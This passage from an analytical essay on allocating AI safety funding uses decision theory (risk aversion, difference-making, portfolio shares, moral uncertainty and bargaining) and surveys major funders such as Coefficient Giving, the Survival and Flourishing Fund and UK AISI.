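The steady project leads to a world worth 10 or 20, with equal chances, and the variable project to a world worth 10 or 30. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose the variable project, however cautious they are, because it stochastically dominates the steady one, in Tarsney's terms. But the steady project makes a difference of 10 whatever happens, while the variable one makes a difference of 0 or 30. With r(p) = p², a donor who judges projects by the difference they make values the steady project at 10 and the variable one at 7.5, and funds the steady one.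 This donor ignores that the variable project helps only when the world would otherwise be worse.

The problem gets worse with more donors. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. A risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and the two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. With r(p) = p², each donor values the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project. Together they do 3 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen their risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain. A thousand such donors, in 500 pairs, would do 1,500 lives' worth of good instead of 2,000.

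Alignment funders could easily be in this position. Suppose one funder backs a research programme that will work only if advanced AI resembles today's language models, and another backs a programme that will work only if it doesn't. Each programme is a gamble for its funder, but one of the two assumptions must be true. If both funders switch to a modest project with reliable results, the world loses a nearly certain success.

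People who care only about results can also fail together. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly where the other would go. But Rio and Renzo could know everything about each other's plans and still both play safe. Greaves and colleagues prove that this can't happen to people who assign the same probabilities and maximise the same expected utility. Such people always have at least one best joint plan that none has reason to abandon.

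Aversion to ambiguity in one's own effect causes the same problem. Suppose two donors bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black, one on each colour. Exactly one of them will win, so their joint result is not ambiguous. Each may still prefer to bet for a smaller prize on an urn with a known mix. If both switch and still bet on opposite colours, one of them is again certain to win, but the prize is smaller.

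Greaves and colleagues (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) don't claim that the argument from joint failure is conclusive. Someone could reply that a benevolent attitude may produce bad results when many people share it. That seems weak, since the main reason to call benevolence a virtue is that it tends to make things go well. Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by being averse to risk in what they achieve *together*. But then it's hard to see why the group should include only the two of them, and if it includes everyone, they are back to caring about the world.

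### The trouble with "doing nothing"

A funder who values the difference it makes must choose a baseline, and that choice can determine which agenda it should fund. Take a foundation that has funded agenda A for years and will renew the grant unless someone objects. If it treats renewal as the baseline, cancelling A gives it a 0.99% chance of causing an extinction that the grant would have averted. With r(p) = p², cancelling is worth −1.32, and spending the money on C instead raises that only to about −1.1. So a foundation that already funds A should keep funding it, while an otherwise identical foundation that doesn't should refuse to start, and an impartial person can hardly accept both conclusions.

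Almost any action also has side effects that nobody can foresee. A grant changes who meets whom, who gets a job and which paper appears first. Suppose such accidents give funding C a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning a mediocre future into one of astronomical suffering, and an equal chance of doing the reverse. They don't change the overall probability of either future, so C's expected value stays the same. But C's value to a difference-making funder falls from 0.24 to −0.84, because such a funder gives the possible harm nearly all the weight. A funder who applied this reasoning to every decision would never do anything.

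In practice, funders avoid this problem by leaving out effects they can't foresee. That may be sensible, but it needs its own justification, and it favours agendas whose side effects nobody has studied.

### Responsibility for harm

The best case for wanting one's own work to make a difference appeals to something other than benevolence. Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors who are averse to wasted effort really want their own lives to be meaningful, and doubt that this desire is coherent if the meaning is supposed to come from doing good. But they allow that morality may include more than benevolence. Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and a funder whose grant helps create a misaligned AI system seems responsible for the result in a way that bystanders are not.

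In a famous example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man named Jim can save the rest of a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Many people who think Jim should shoot still feel that he has a strong reason not to. Greaves and colleagues reply that donors can less easily appeal to such a reason, because they usually present their caution as a way of doing good. That is fair to many donors, but it doesn't show that a donor who really is worried about causing harm is making a mistake.

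However, responsibility for harm supports much less than the full attitude. A funder could give a grant's harms more weight than its benefits and otherwise maximise expected value. If harm counts double, A is worth 0.55 and still comes first. If it counts triple, A falls to 0.50, behind B at 0.54. A is worse than no grant only if harm counts about twelve times as much. The extra weight doesn't change B's value, because B has no chance of doing harm in the example. Concern about causing harm can therefore explain some reluctance to fund A, but not why a funder would value B at a five-hundredth of C.

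Accountability is a more practical defence. People who spend public money or donations have to explain what they achieved, which is hard when a project had only a 0.1% chance of mattering enormously. Measurable results also let outsiders catch bad projects early. This is a good reason to value evidence, but a funder can include that value in an ordinary expected-value calculation by counting what a project teaches as one of its benefits. Trustees can also publish their reasoning in advance, so that critics can judge it even though the result may never be visible.

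A funder might also focus on the difference a grant makes because that is easier to estimate. Nobody can estimate the total value of the world, but someone who funds a safety tool can reasonably guess how many incidents it will prevent. This justifies averaging the grant's estimated effects, but not giving extra weight to the cases where it has no effect. As the coin example shows, the world may be doing well anyway in those cases.

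### Backfire or credit?

Funders with this attitude will favour agendas with measurable results and little chance of backfiring, and C fits that description best. Within A, they will prefer a monitor that catches sabotage this year to a theory of how a superintelligent system might form goals. Within B, they may find little to fund, except perhaps work that also prevents harms people can observe now.

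But work can produce measurable results without making a difference. A filter that blocks thousands of dangerous requests makes no difference if the AI company would have built one anyway, and companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent harms that customers and regulators notice. If there is an even chance that someone else would have done C's work, C's expected value halves to 0.245 and its value under r(p) = p² drops from 0.24 to 0.06. C still ranks first in the example, but a funder who chose it for the security of a visible result has a 75% chance of making no difference.

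Some reluctance to fund A is reasonable under any decision rule, because near misses and complacency are real dangers. A funder can check whether these dangers explain their reluctance by imagining that another foundation makes the same grant. If they fear that the project will backfire, they should be just as worried, and might even pay for an independent review that could stop it. Feeling relieved that the failure would now be the other foundation's means that they were worried about being responsible for it.

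A funder can also consider a project that might fail but can't do harm, like B in the example. Fear of backfire is no reason to reject it. A funder who still dislikes it because it will almost certainly achieve nothing is objecting to wasted effort, and should ask whether that waste matters for anyone except the person doing the work.

A third check is to imagine a large anonymous pool that funds the same work, where nobody can trace a result to any one donor. A funder who would be happy for the pool to back A, but wouldn't back it alone, probably cares about credit, or at least about having a result to point to. If the funder thinks the pool shouldn't back A either, the estimates in the project's profile may be too optimistic. The funder can correct this by entering a higher chance of backfire in the profile, where it will count under every rule.

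## Turning a ranking into a budget or a career choice

A ranking shows which agenda should get the first dollar, but not how to divide the rest. The first million dollars for an agenda usually funds its best projects, and later millions fund weaker ones. At some point the next project in agenda A does less good than the best unfunded project in B or C, and the next dollar should go to that project instead. This is true for both cautious funders and those who maximise expected value, so a divided budget isn't evidence of caution.

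### Diminishing returns

Suppose an agenda's gain grows with the square root of spending on it, so four times the money does twice as much good. Let s be the agenda's score, meaning its gain if it gets the whole budget, and let x be its share of the budget. Then its gain is s√x, and a small increase in its share adds gain at a rate of s/(2√x). If that rate is higher for one agenda than another, the funder can do more good by moving money to it. The best division therefore makes the rates equal, which requires √x to be proportional to s. Each agenda's share is then proportional to the square of its score.

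Under expected value, A, B and C score 0.607, 0.540 and 0.490. The squares are 0.368, 0.292 and 0.240, which add up to 0.900, so A gets 0.368/0.900 of the budget, or 41%. The scores under the other rules lead to very different budgets:

| Rule | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| REU with k = 2 | 30% | 52% | 18% |
| Difference-making risk aversion with k = 2 | 0% | 0.0005% | Nearly 100% |

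A gets nothing in the bottom row because its score there is negative, and B gets about $5 in every million.

The divided budget has an expected gain of 0.949, compared with 0.607 if all the money goes to A. The exact shares matter much less than dividing the money. Three equal shares would gain 0.945, while leaving out C would lower the gain to 0.812.

The calculation adds the agendas' gains as if none affected the others. This is accurate when the gains are small. With k = 2, A, B and C at full strength gain 2.52 together, and their separate gains add up to 2.51. It would be badly wrong for large effects, because two independent projects that each removed 60% of a danger would together remove 84% of it, but adding their effects would give 120%. Adding also suits difference-making risk aversion less well, because splitting money can reduce the chance of achieving nothing, as it did for Mustafa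 and his two charities. That hardly matters in the running example, because A and B would almost certainly achieve nothing anyway.

The square root is an assumption too. If gains were proportional to spending raised to the power 0.9, the expected-value shares would be 70%, 22% and 8%. With constant returns, A would get everything. Small donors face nearly constant returns, as Christiano pointed out, so they should normally give the whole gift to whichever agenda would do the most good with the next dollar.

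Large funders see returns diminish in practice. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that in 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered its threshold for funding a project from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. If returns were exactly proportional to the square root of spending, halving the threshold would correspond to quadrupling spending.

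### Hedging between charities

Lara Buchak gives a separate reason to divide a gift, which applies even when returns are constant. Her donor has $200 for two charities. Every $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective the charity turns out to be, and the donor doesn't know which charities are effective. Suppose each has a 50% chance. Then $200 does 3 units of good on average however the donor divides it, so expected value provides no reason to split. For a donor with r(p) = p², the best choice depends on how the two charities' results are related:

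| Relation between the charities | All to one charity | $100 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both are effective or neither is | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Independent | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Exactly one is effective | 2.50 | 3.00 |

In the bottom row, splitting guarantees 3 units. A risk-averse donor would split the money there even if one charity were somewhat worse on average.

Ambiguity can provide a similar reason to split. Suppose the donor knows only that each charity's chance of being effective is either 25% or 75%. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value of 2.5 on the lower estimate. If one charity's chance is 25% whenever the other's is 75%, splitting evenly has an expected value of 5 either way. But if both chances might be 25% at once, the expected value of splitting can also fall to 2.5, so splitting doesn't protect against the worst case.

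Buchak describes three exceptions, in which even a risk-averse donor might give everything to one charity. One is when that charity insures against a danger the world already faces. In her example, two charities distribute vitamins, and the first charity's vitamins are highly effective exactly when the population has the disease they work against. Suppose the disease makes the world 3 units worse. With the probabilities above and independent charities, giving everything to the first is worth 1.25 to the risk-averse donor, splitting is worth 0.88, and giving everything to the second is worth 0.50.

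Another exception arises when background uncertainty meets Tarsney's conditions, because the charity with the higher expected value can then stochastically dominate an even split.

The remaining exception is the most useful for alignment funders. Suppose exactly one of the two charities is effective, and other people have already given $200 to the first. If the donor gives $200 to the second, the total funding is balanced, and everyone's money together is certain to do 6 units of good. For the risk-averse donor, the combined result is worth only 5.5 if the gift is split and 5 if it all goes to the first charity.

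A donor who cares only about the difference their own gift makes ignores this, because they treat the other people's $200 as part of the background. That donor will split their own $200 as before. Buchak suggests that this attitude may explain why so many people divide even small gifts.

### An easy problem or a hard one

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and different research agendas plausibly succeed at different levels of difficulty. Better versions of today's training methods may be enough if alignment is easy, but nearly useless if it's hard. Research on how to prove that a system can't be made safe would be wasted if alignment is easy, but might persuade governments to stop AI development if it's hard.

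Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers are already mostly sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of that and raise the alarm. Anthropic calls its answer a "portfolio approach" and says it doesn't want to bet on a single scenario.

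Much of Anthropic's stated reasoning is about where research will achieve the most, even though the approach sounds like hedging. The company concentrates on intermediate scenarios because it thinks safety research is most likely to have "an outsized impact" there. A funder who maximises expected value would do the same, for the reason behind Shlegeris's S-shaped curve. Part of the reasoning is more precautionary, because the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic therefore says it should assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence otherwise.

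Uncertainty about timing creates a similar choice. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a team that plans only for the case where transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines".

Whether an even spread is the best hedge depends on what the funder is averse to. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the future is worth 60 units if it's easy and 20 if it's hard. With the full budget, the easy-case project adds 4 units if alignment is easy and nothing if it's hard, while the hard-case project adds 4 units if alignment is hard and nothing if it's easy. Either project has half the effect with half the budget.

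| Gain | Easy-case project | Even split | Hard-case project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the world with r(p) = p² | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference made with r(p) = p² | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the funder who looks at the difference it makes prefers the even split, because that split guarantees that the funder achieves something. A funder averse to the world going badly should put everything into the hard-case project, which acts as insurance by helping when things would otherwise be worst, as in Buchak's vitamin example.

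But research may achieve less when the problem is hard. For this risk-averse funder, the hard-case project is as good as the easy-case one only if it adds at least 1.33 units in the hard case. If alignment is so hard that research can't help, insurance has to come from something else, such as evidence that persuades people not to build the systems.

### What the main funders support

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. By its own account, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. A broader tally of its AI grants comes to about $400 million for 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, more than the $351 million for all of 2025.

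Some of that money is in large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will scale up rigorous alignment research. This is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far and could be up to 16% of its total for the year. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

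Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is much smaller but closer to agenda B. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it gave about $30 million in 2025 and focuses on conflict involving AI, misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. Its past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk. It has committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate. It describes a budget of up to $100 million a year, but that includes investments and work on animal welfare, so it isn't directly comparable to the $30 million.

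The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by what they do and estimates that about 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

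Governments also fund alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, whose partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and that new partners brought total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The projects range from the economics of incentives to mathematical methods for making training results more predictable.

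None of these funders divides its spending into extinction, s-risk and moderate harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants comes closest, because readers can classify the recipients themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, received $200,000, or 0.6% of the total. Including Modeling Cooperation and Compassion in Machine Learning, which may also do relevant work, raises the share to only about 1%.

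Macroscopic Ventures' grants make the funding less lopsided. But even if all of its 2025 grants counted as work on s-risks, they would be about 7% of the combined total given that year by Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The true share is hard to estimate because keeping fanatics from misusing AI could also prevent extinction or moderate harms.

Paper counts by research topic are easier to find than spending by topic. Among about 2,300 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are on training models to behave well. Only 45 are on safety among several AI systems, the topic nearest to conflict between AIs, and 9 are on AI control. But conference papers are a poor measure of some fields. Control researchers may publish elsewhere, and one paper can cost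 a hundred times as much as another.

The UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the Alignment Project's work differently. One goal is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and the other is to design systems that don't try. The goals complement each other, because the safeguards matter most if the designs fail. But work toward either goal could reduce the risk of extinction or of moderate harm, so even a complete list of grants under each goal wouldn't show how much money went to A or C.

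### Why a budget doesn't reveal a risk attitude

The funders mostly explain their choices by the value of particular projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked twelve evaluators to estimate how much good each further dollar given to each applicant would do, and asked Tallinn how much to rely on each evaluator. Its software then combined the answers. This is close to the marginal reasoning behind the square rule, except that each applicant gets its own marginal-value curve.

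Evaluators can spread funding without any of them trying to hedge. One panel recommended $12,000 for the organisation Principles of Intelligence, and another recommended about $1 million. The panels may have disagreed about its value, or one may have left the other to fund it. Either way, the organisation received the two amounts combined.

UK AISI explains its mix by saying that breakthroughs in alignment require several disciplines. Coefficient Giving expects to turn down good proposals so that it can prioritise its most important bets. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) also says the organisation doesn't want to lose its willingness to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics". A funder that maximises expected value could have any of these reasons.

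In the running example, a funder's budget doesn't show their attitude to risk, because a different estimate of B's effect can lead to almost the same split. A funder using REU with k = 2 divides the money 30, 52 and 18. A funder who maximises expected value, but thinks B would lower the chance of astronomical suffering by 0.15 percentage points rather than 0.1, divides it 29, 52 and 19.

A small budget share for s-risk work could mean that funders think s-risks improbable, know of few good projects, expect Macroscopic Ventures to fund the work, or care mainly about making a measurable difference. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to ask the funders for their estimates and what they would do if those estimates changed.

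### Taking other funders into account

The shares of 41%, 32% and 27% apply to all the money in the field, not to each funder's budget. Suppose other funders have already put $70 million into A and $10 million each into B and C. A foundation with another $10 million should compare what the next dollar would do in each agenda. With square-root returns, the next dollar in A would do only 42% as much expected good as one in B.

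| Rule | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $0 | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |
| REU with k = 2 | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| Difference-making risk aversion with k = 2 | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

The foundation gives nothing to A under any of the three rules, although A ranks first by expected value. Two of the worst-case rules would also be simple to apply here. The foundation would give everything to B if it minimised the probability of the worst outcome, and everything to C if it judged each agenda by its lowest credible gain, at least with the ranges in the earlier example.

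The foundation also needs to predict how the other funders will react. Suppose a large funder plans to top up a research group until it reaches a budget of $5 million. If a small donor gives the group $200,000, the large funder gives $200,000 less and spends the money elsewhere. The small donor has in effect paid for the large funder's next-best grant, which may be a good result but isn't the one the donor intended.

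A visible funding gap is also hard to interpret. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't filled the gaps. The poster, who works there, gave several possible reasons. A group may want a wider range of funders, or may be able to use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standard. It may also have outgrown a recent grant, or be waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at it.

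A second funder should treat these reasons differently. If the group wants other supporters, or is stuck in a queue, the gap is a good opportunity. If the group fell short of Coefficient Giving's bar, the second funder should at least find out why. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would probably be easy and useful.

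The Survival and Flourishing Fund coordinates with outside donors in two ways. It makes matching pledges, promising for example to give an organisation $1 for every dollar other donors give, up to a limit. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, partly to broaden the range of funders. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could fund them.

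Future donors matter too. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger considers a projection in which AI donors spend 10% of their assets a year. At that rate, the co-founders' pledge alone would pay out about $11 billion a year. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would add about $560 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

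Nobody knows which causes the new donors will choose. A funder who expects them to favour well-known alignment groups has a reason to support agendas those donors are likely to overlook. Funders also have a reason to spend early on small organisations in any agenda. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

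### Choosing what to work on

A researcher can't follow the square rule. It takes years to become good at studying neural networks or modelling how AI systems bargain, and someone who spent 41% of each week on one and 32% on the other would probably do both badly. Most people have to pick one agenda, at least for a few years.

Researchers choosing an agenda can still ask where the field is short of people. Suppose 60 researchers work on A, 15 on B and 25 on C, and labour has the same square-root returns as money. Another researcher of average ability would then add about 1.8 times as much expected value in B as in A. Someone who would be twice as productive in A as in B should still choose A. Differences in fit that large seem common in research, so fit can easily outweigh a moderate difference between agendas. Spending a few months on a project in each agenda is probably a better test of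 fit than introspection.

The value of taking a job also depends on how replaceable the researcher is. If a researcher turns down a job and the employer hires someone 90% as good, the employer loses only a tenth of the value the researcher would have added. The researcher's choice then matters mainly because it changes what other work the two people do. If the employer hires nobody, it loses everything the researcher would have done there.

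*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that AI grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving are often of the second kind. Coefficient Giving regularly hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, and a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Commenters were less sure how many readers this applied to. One pointed out that the successful young hires mentioned in the discussion had all been to Harvard or Oxford. An organisation can be badly short of staff and still reject almost everyone who applies, so applicants need evidence about their own chances as well as about the shortage.

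Researchers also have more reason than a sole funder to take long shots. Suppose a safe project is certain to do 3 units of good, while a bold one has a 5% chance of doing 100. Someone who applies r(p) = p² to their own results values the bold project at 0.25 and rejects it. But if 100 researchers each choose a bold project, and the projects succeed or fail independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. Under the same risk function, their combined results are worth about 379, compared with 300 if everyone chooses a safe project.

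If 99 others are already working on bold projects, one more bold project adds about 4.4 units to the value of the combined results, which is close to its expected value of 5 and well above the safe project's 3. So a risk-averse researcher who cares about the field's success rather than their own should usually choose the bold project.

The argument assumes that the projects' outcomes are independent. If all 100 bold projects rest on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being true, they succeed or fail together, and their combined value to the risk-averse field is only 25. A funder who pays for an entire field and puts all the money into one idea with a 5% chance of success is in the same position. Unlike a single researcher who tries that idea, the funder has no one else's results to fall back on.

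The argument also depends on every success adding the same amount of value. If the field needs only one breakthrough, and 99 people each have an independent 5% chance of making it, another person with the same chance has only about a 0.03% chance of succeeding when all the others fail. Long shots are therefore most attractive when few other people are trying similar things.

The project must also be unable to do much harm. Because the field has many other researchers, one person's wasted year sets it back very little. But a researcher who publishes a method for evading safety monitors could damage everyone's work at once, and having many other researchers doesn't make that harm any smaller. A researcher should therefore be about as cautious about backfire as a sole funder would be.

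A researcher can reasonably refuse to gamble their savings or career while being happy to gamble on how much good they do. *Counterfactual Giving* defends this combination and suggests a way to plan donations that suits it. In one example, an engineer works at a start-up that has a 25% chance of going public. The engineer will earn $200,000 if it does and $100,000 if it doesn't. Giving 10% in either case would fund 25 school scholarships on average. If the engineer instead gives about $59,000 if the company goes public and nothing otherwise, the average rises to 29, and the engineer is just as well off on average.

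A researcher with shares in an AI company could do something similar, and someone planning a risky independent project could save before starting it. According to the paper, such plans work only if people keep their promises when the good year comes. Funders can also help by paying researchers enough that a failed project isn't a personal disaster, so that fewer of them pass up good gambles because they need to pay rent.

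### How portfolios go wrong

A grant of $20,000 can't employ a researcher for a year, and ten grants of that size may achieve less than one grant of $200,000. The formula doesn't account for this, because its square-root assumption makes the first dollar given to any agenda with a positive score extremely valuable, so it never leaves such an agenda out. Some funders also diversify for show. A foundation that gives a little to s-risk work so that its annual report covers every danger should either find a complete project to fund or leave the work to someone else.

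Others apply the ideal shares to their own budget and ignore everyone else's. In the example with $70 million already in A, a foundation that split its $10 million into shares of 41, 32 and 27 percent would send $4.1 million to A, the agenda that needed it least. The opposite mistake is to rush into a neglected agenda without asking why others avoided it, because sometimes they had a good reason.

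The most serious mistake is to treat agendas as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose each of two projects has a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one works. But suppose both depend on AI companies letting outside researchers inspect their models, and there is a 60% chance that companies will. If they do, each project independently has an 83% chance of working. Each still has about a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 58%. Adding more projects with the same requirement can never raise it above 60%.

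Projects from different academic disciplines can depend on the same assumption. The Alignment Project's 60 projects cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but most of them will probably prevent harm only if AI developers adopt the results. A project that gives governments a way to enforce safety standards might add more protection than another project from a new discipline. To find shared assumptions, a funder can list what would have to be true for each grant to succeed and see which conditions recur.

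Funding sources can also share an assumption. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and says that a mix of funders helps it stay independent and cope with changes in funding. Having five sources protects it if one foundation changes its priorities, but helps less if a fall in AI share prices hurts several of them at once. Stan warns that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Macroscopic Ventures was an early investor in Anthropic, so a crash could cut funding for A and B together, even if donors had divided their money carefully between them.

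## Deciding when the right rule is in doubt

Each budget so far has used a single decision rule, but many funders won't be sure which rule to use. A funder may find the arguments for expected value persuasive but still think the worst futures deserve extra weight, and also dread a lifetime of giving that changed nothing. These attitudes lead to different choices in the running example, where Agenda A ranks first by expected value, B under REU with k = 2, and C under difference-making risk aversion with k = 2.

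Suppose a funder's credences (degrees of belief) are 50% in expected value, 30% in REU and 20% in difference-making risk aversion. If Buchak is right that people may rationally differ in their attitudes to risk, these numbers measure how strongly the funder is drawn to each attitude rather than doubt about a fact. Either way, the funder needs a procedure for turning them into a decision.

### Following the most credible rule

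The simplest procedure is to pick the rule with the highest credence and ignore the others. Here that rule is expected value, so the whole grant goes to A, or 41% of it with diminishing returns. The funder never has to compare scores from different rules.

But half of the funder's credence is in rules that rank A below B, and one of them rates A as worse than no grant. The result also depends on how the funder counts rules. Suppose the funder can't decide whether to value astronomical suffering at −500 or −1,000, and so lists expected value as two rules, one for each figure, with 25% credence in each. REU is then the most credible rule at 30%, and the funder gives everything to B, although its beliefs haven't changed.

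### Averaging the scores

A funder can instead multiply each rule's score for an agenda by the credence in that rule, and add up the results. This treats rules the way expected value treats outcomes. It requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the winner:

| Scale | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as they stand | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Under each rule, best agenda = 1 and no grant = 0 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
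| Under each rule, best agenda = 1 and worst agenda = 0 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

There is a decent argument for leaving the scores as they stand. A guaranteed gain of one unit scores 1 under all three rules, so every score is equivalent to some guaranteed gain. Moral theories that disagree about what is valuable have no such shared reference point. However, the best score under difference-making risk aversion is only 0.24, compared with 1.06 under REU, so a 20% credence in that rule has little effect on the average. Someone who takes the rule seriously could fairly complain that its small scores reduce its influence further, on top of its low credence.

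*Moral Uncertainty*, a book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, discusses statistical ways of putting theories on an equal footing. One is to rescale each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same spread. In the running example, this puts A first. But the results of such methods depend on which options the funder includes. If "no grant" counts as a fourth option in the bottom row of the table, the averages become 0.73, 0.81 and 0.78, and B overtakes A. No rule ranks "no grant" first, so it seems odd that including it changes the choice.

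The book also considers voting, which needs only each rule's ranking of the agendas. In a Borda count, an agenda gets two points for coming first under a rule, one for second and none for third. These points are multiplied by the credence in that rule and then added up across the rules. A and B tie at 1.3 points, and C gets 0.4. Adding "no grant" as a fourth option breaks the tie in favour of B, so voting has the same weakness.

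Averaging is also vulnerable to extreme rules. Suppose the funder has a 1% credence in a rule that gives so much weight to astronomical suffering that B scores 1,000. That rule adds 10 points to B's average, about 17 times as much as all the others combined. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* on its giving model cites the danger of one extreme view taking over the budget as a reason to give priority to bargaining methods.

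### Giving each rule a share of the budget

Under this procedure, the funder divides the money among the rules in proportion to its credence in each and spends each portion as that rule recommends. An extreme rule with 1% credence then determines how 1% of the money is spent, however large its scores are. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe a similar split between charities as intuitively attractive and already widely used, though no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported it.

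Using the budgets worked out for each rule alone, the shares are:

| Rule and credence | To agenda A | To agenda B | To agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 50% | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| REU, 30% | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Difference-making risk aversion, 20% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total, as a percentage of the budget | 30 | 32 | 39 |

C gets the most money, although only the least credible rule, difference-making risk aversion, ranks it first. Nearly all of that rule's portion goes to C. The portions for expected value and REU are divided among agendas, and C gets some of each because its first few projects are worth funding under both rules. If each portion had gone entirely to its rule's top agenda, the split would have been 50, 30 and 20.

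C's lead also depends on spending each portion without looking at the others. If three grant officers each controlled one portion and could see one another's plans, the difference-making officer would put their 20% of the budget into C and the REU officer would put their 30% into B. The expected-value officer would see that B and C already had most of what expected value recommends for them, and would give 41% of the total budget to A, 2% to B and 7% to C. The totals would be 41% for A, 32% for B and 27% for C, exactly what expected value recommends on its own.

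Neither version seems quite right. When the officers ignore one another, they give C more than is recommended by two rules that together hold 80% of the credence. When they take one another into account, two rules that together hold half the credence have no effect on the final budget. The summary of "Bargaining among worldviews" on Rethink Priorities' page for Derek Shiller also describes reasons why final spending might depart from proportional shares.

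Separate shares can also waste opportunities to compromise. Suppose a budget is split equally between two rules, and returns are constant. Given the whole budget, project X would score 10 under the first rule and 0 under the second, project Y would do the reverse, and project Z would score 8 under both. Spending each half on the project that scores highest under its rule gives a score of 5 under each, whereas spending everything on Z gives 8 under both. The running example has no equivalent of Z. Starting from 30, 32 and 39, any change that raises the score under one rule lowers it under another.

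### Bargaining

To find compromises like Z, a funder can imagine a moral parliament, in which a delegate for each rule negotiates over the whole budget and has influence in proportion to the credence in that rule. The most common way to predict the result is the Nash bargaining solution, which comes from game theory and works as follows:

1. Choose a fallback, meaning what happens if the delegates fail to agree.
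2. For each possible budget, calculate how much each delegate gains compared with the fallback, according to that delegate's rule.
3. Raise each gain to the power of the credence in the rule, and multiply the results together.
4. Choose the budget with the highest product, provided that no delegate does worse than under the fallback.

This avoids the need for a common unit, because doubling every score under one rule multiplies all the products by the same number, so the same budget wins. But the result depends heavily on the fallback. If the funder makes no grants when talks fail, the bargain in the running example gives 14% to A, 29% to B and 57% to C. If each delegate would otherwise spend a separate portion independently, the bargain stays at 30%, 32% and 39%, because no change would suit all three.

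When the fallback is no grants, C does well in the bargain because the expected-value delegate gives up little by moving money to it. The bargained budget still achieves 94% of the highest possible expected gain, and it raises the difference-making delegate's score to 0.14, from 0.06 under the expected-value budget. In a compromise, each side is supposed to give up what it values least. But a rule that rates nearly every option poorly can get more than its credence seems to justify, because its delegate has so much to gain from concessions.

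### Does the doubt ever end?

The procedures give noticeably different budgets:

| Procedure | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
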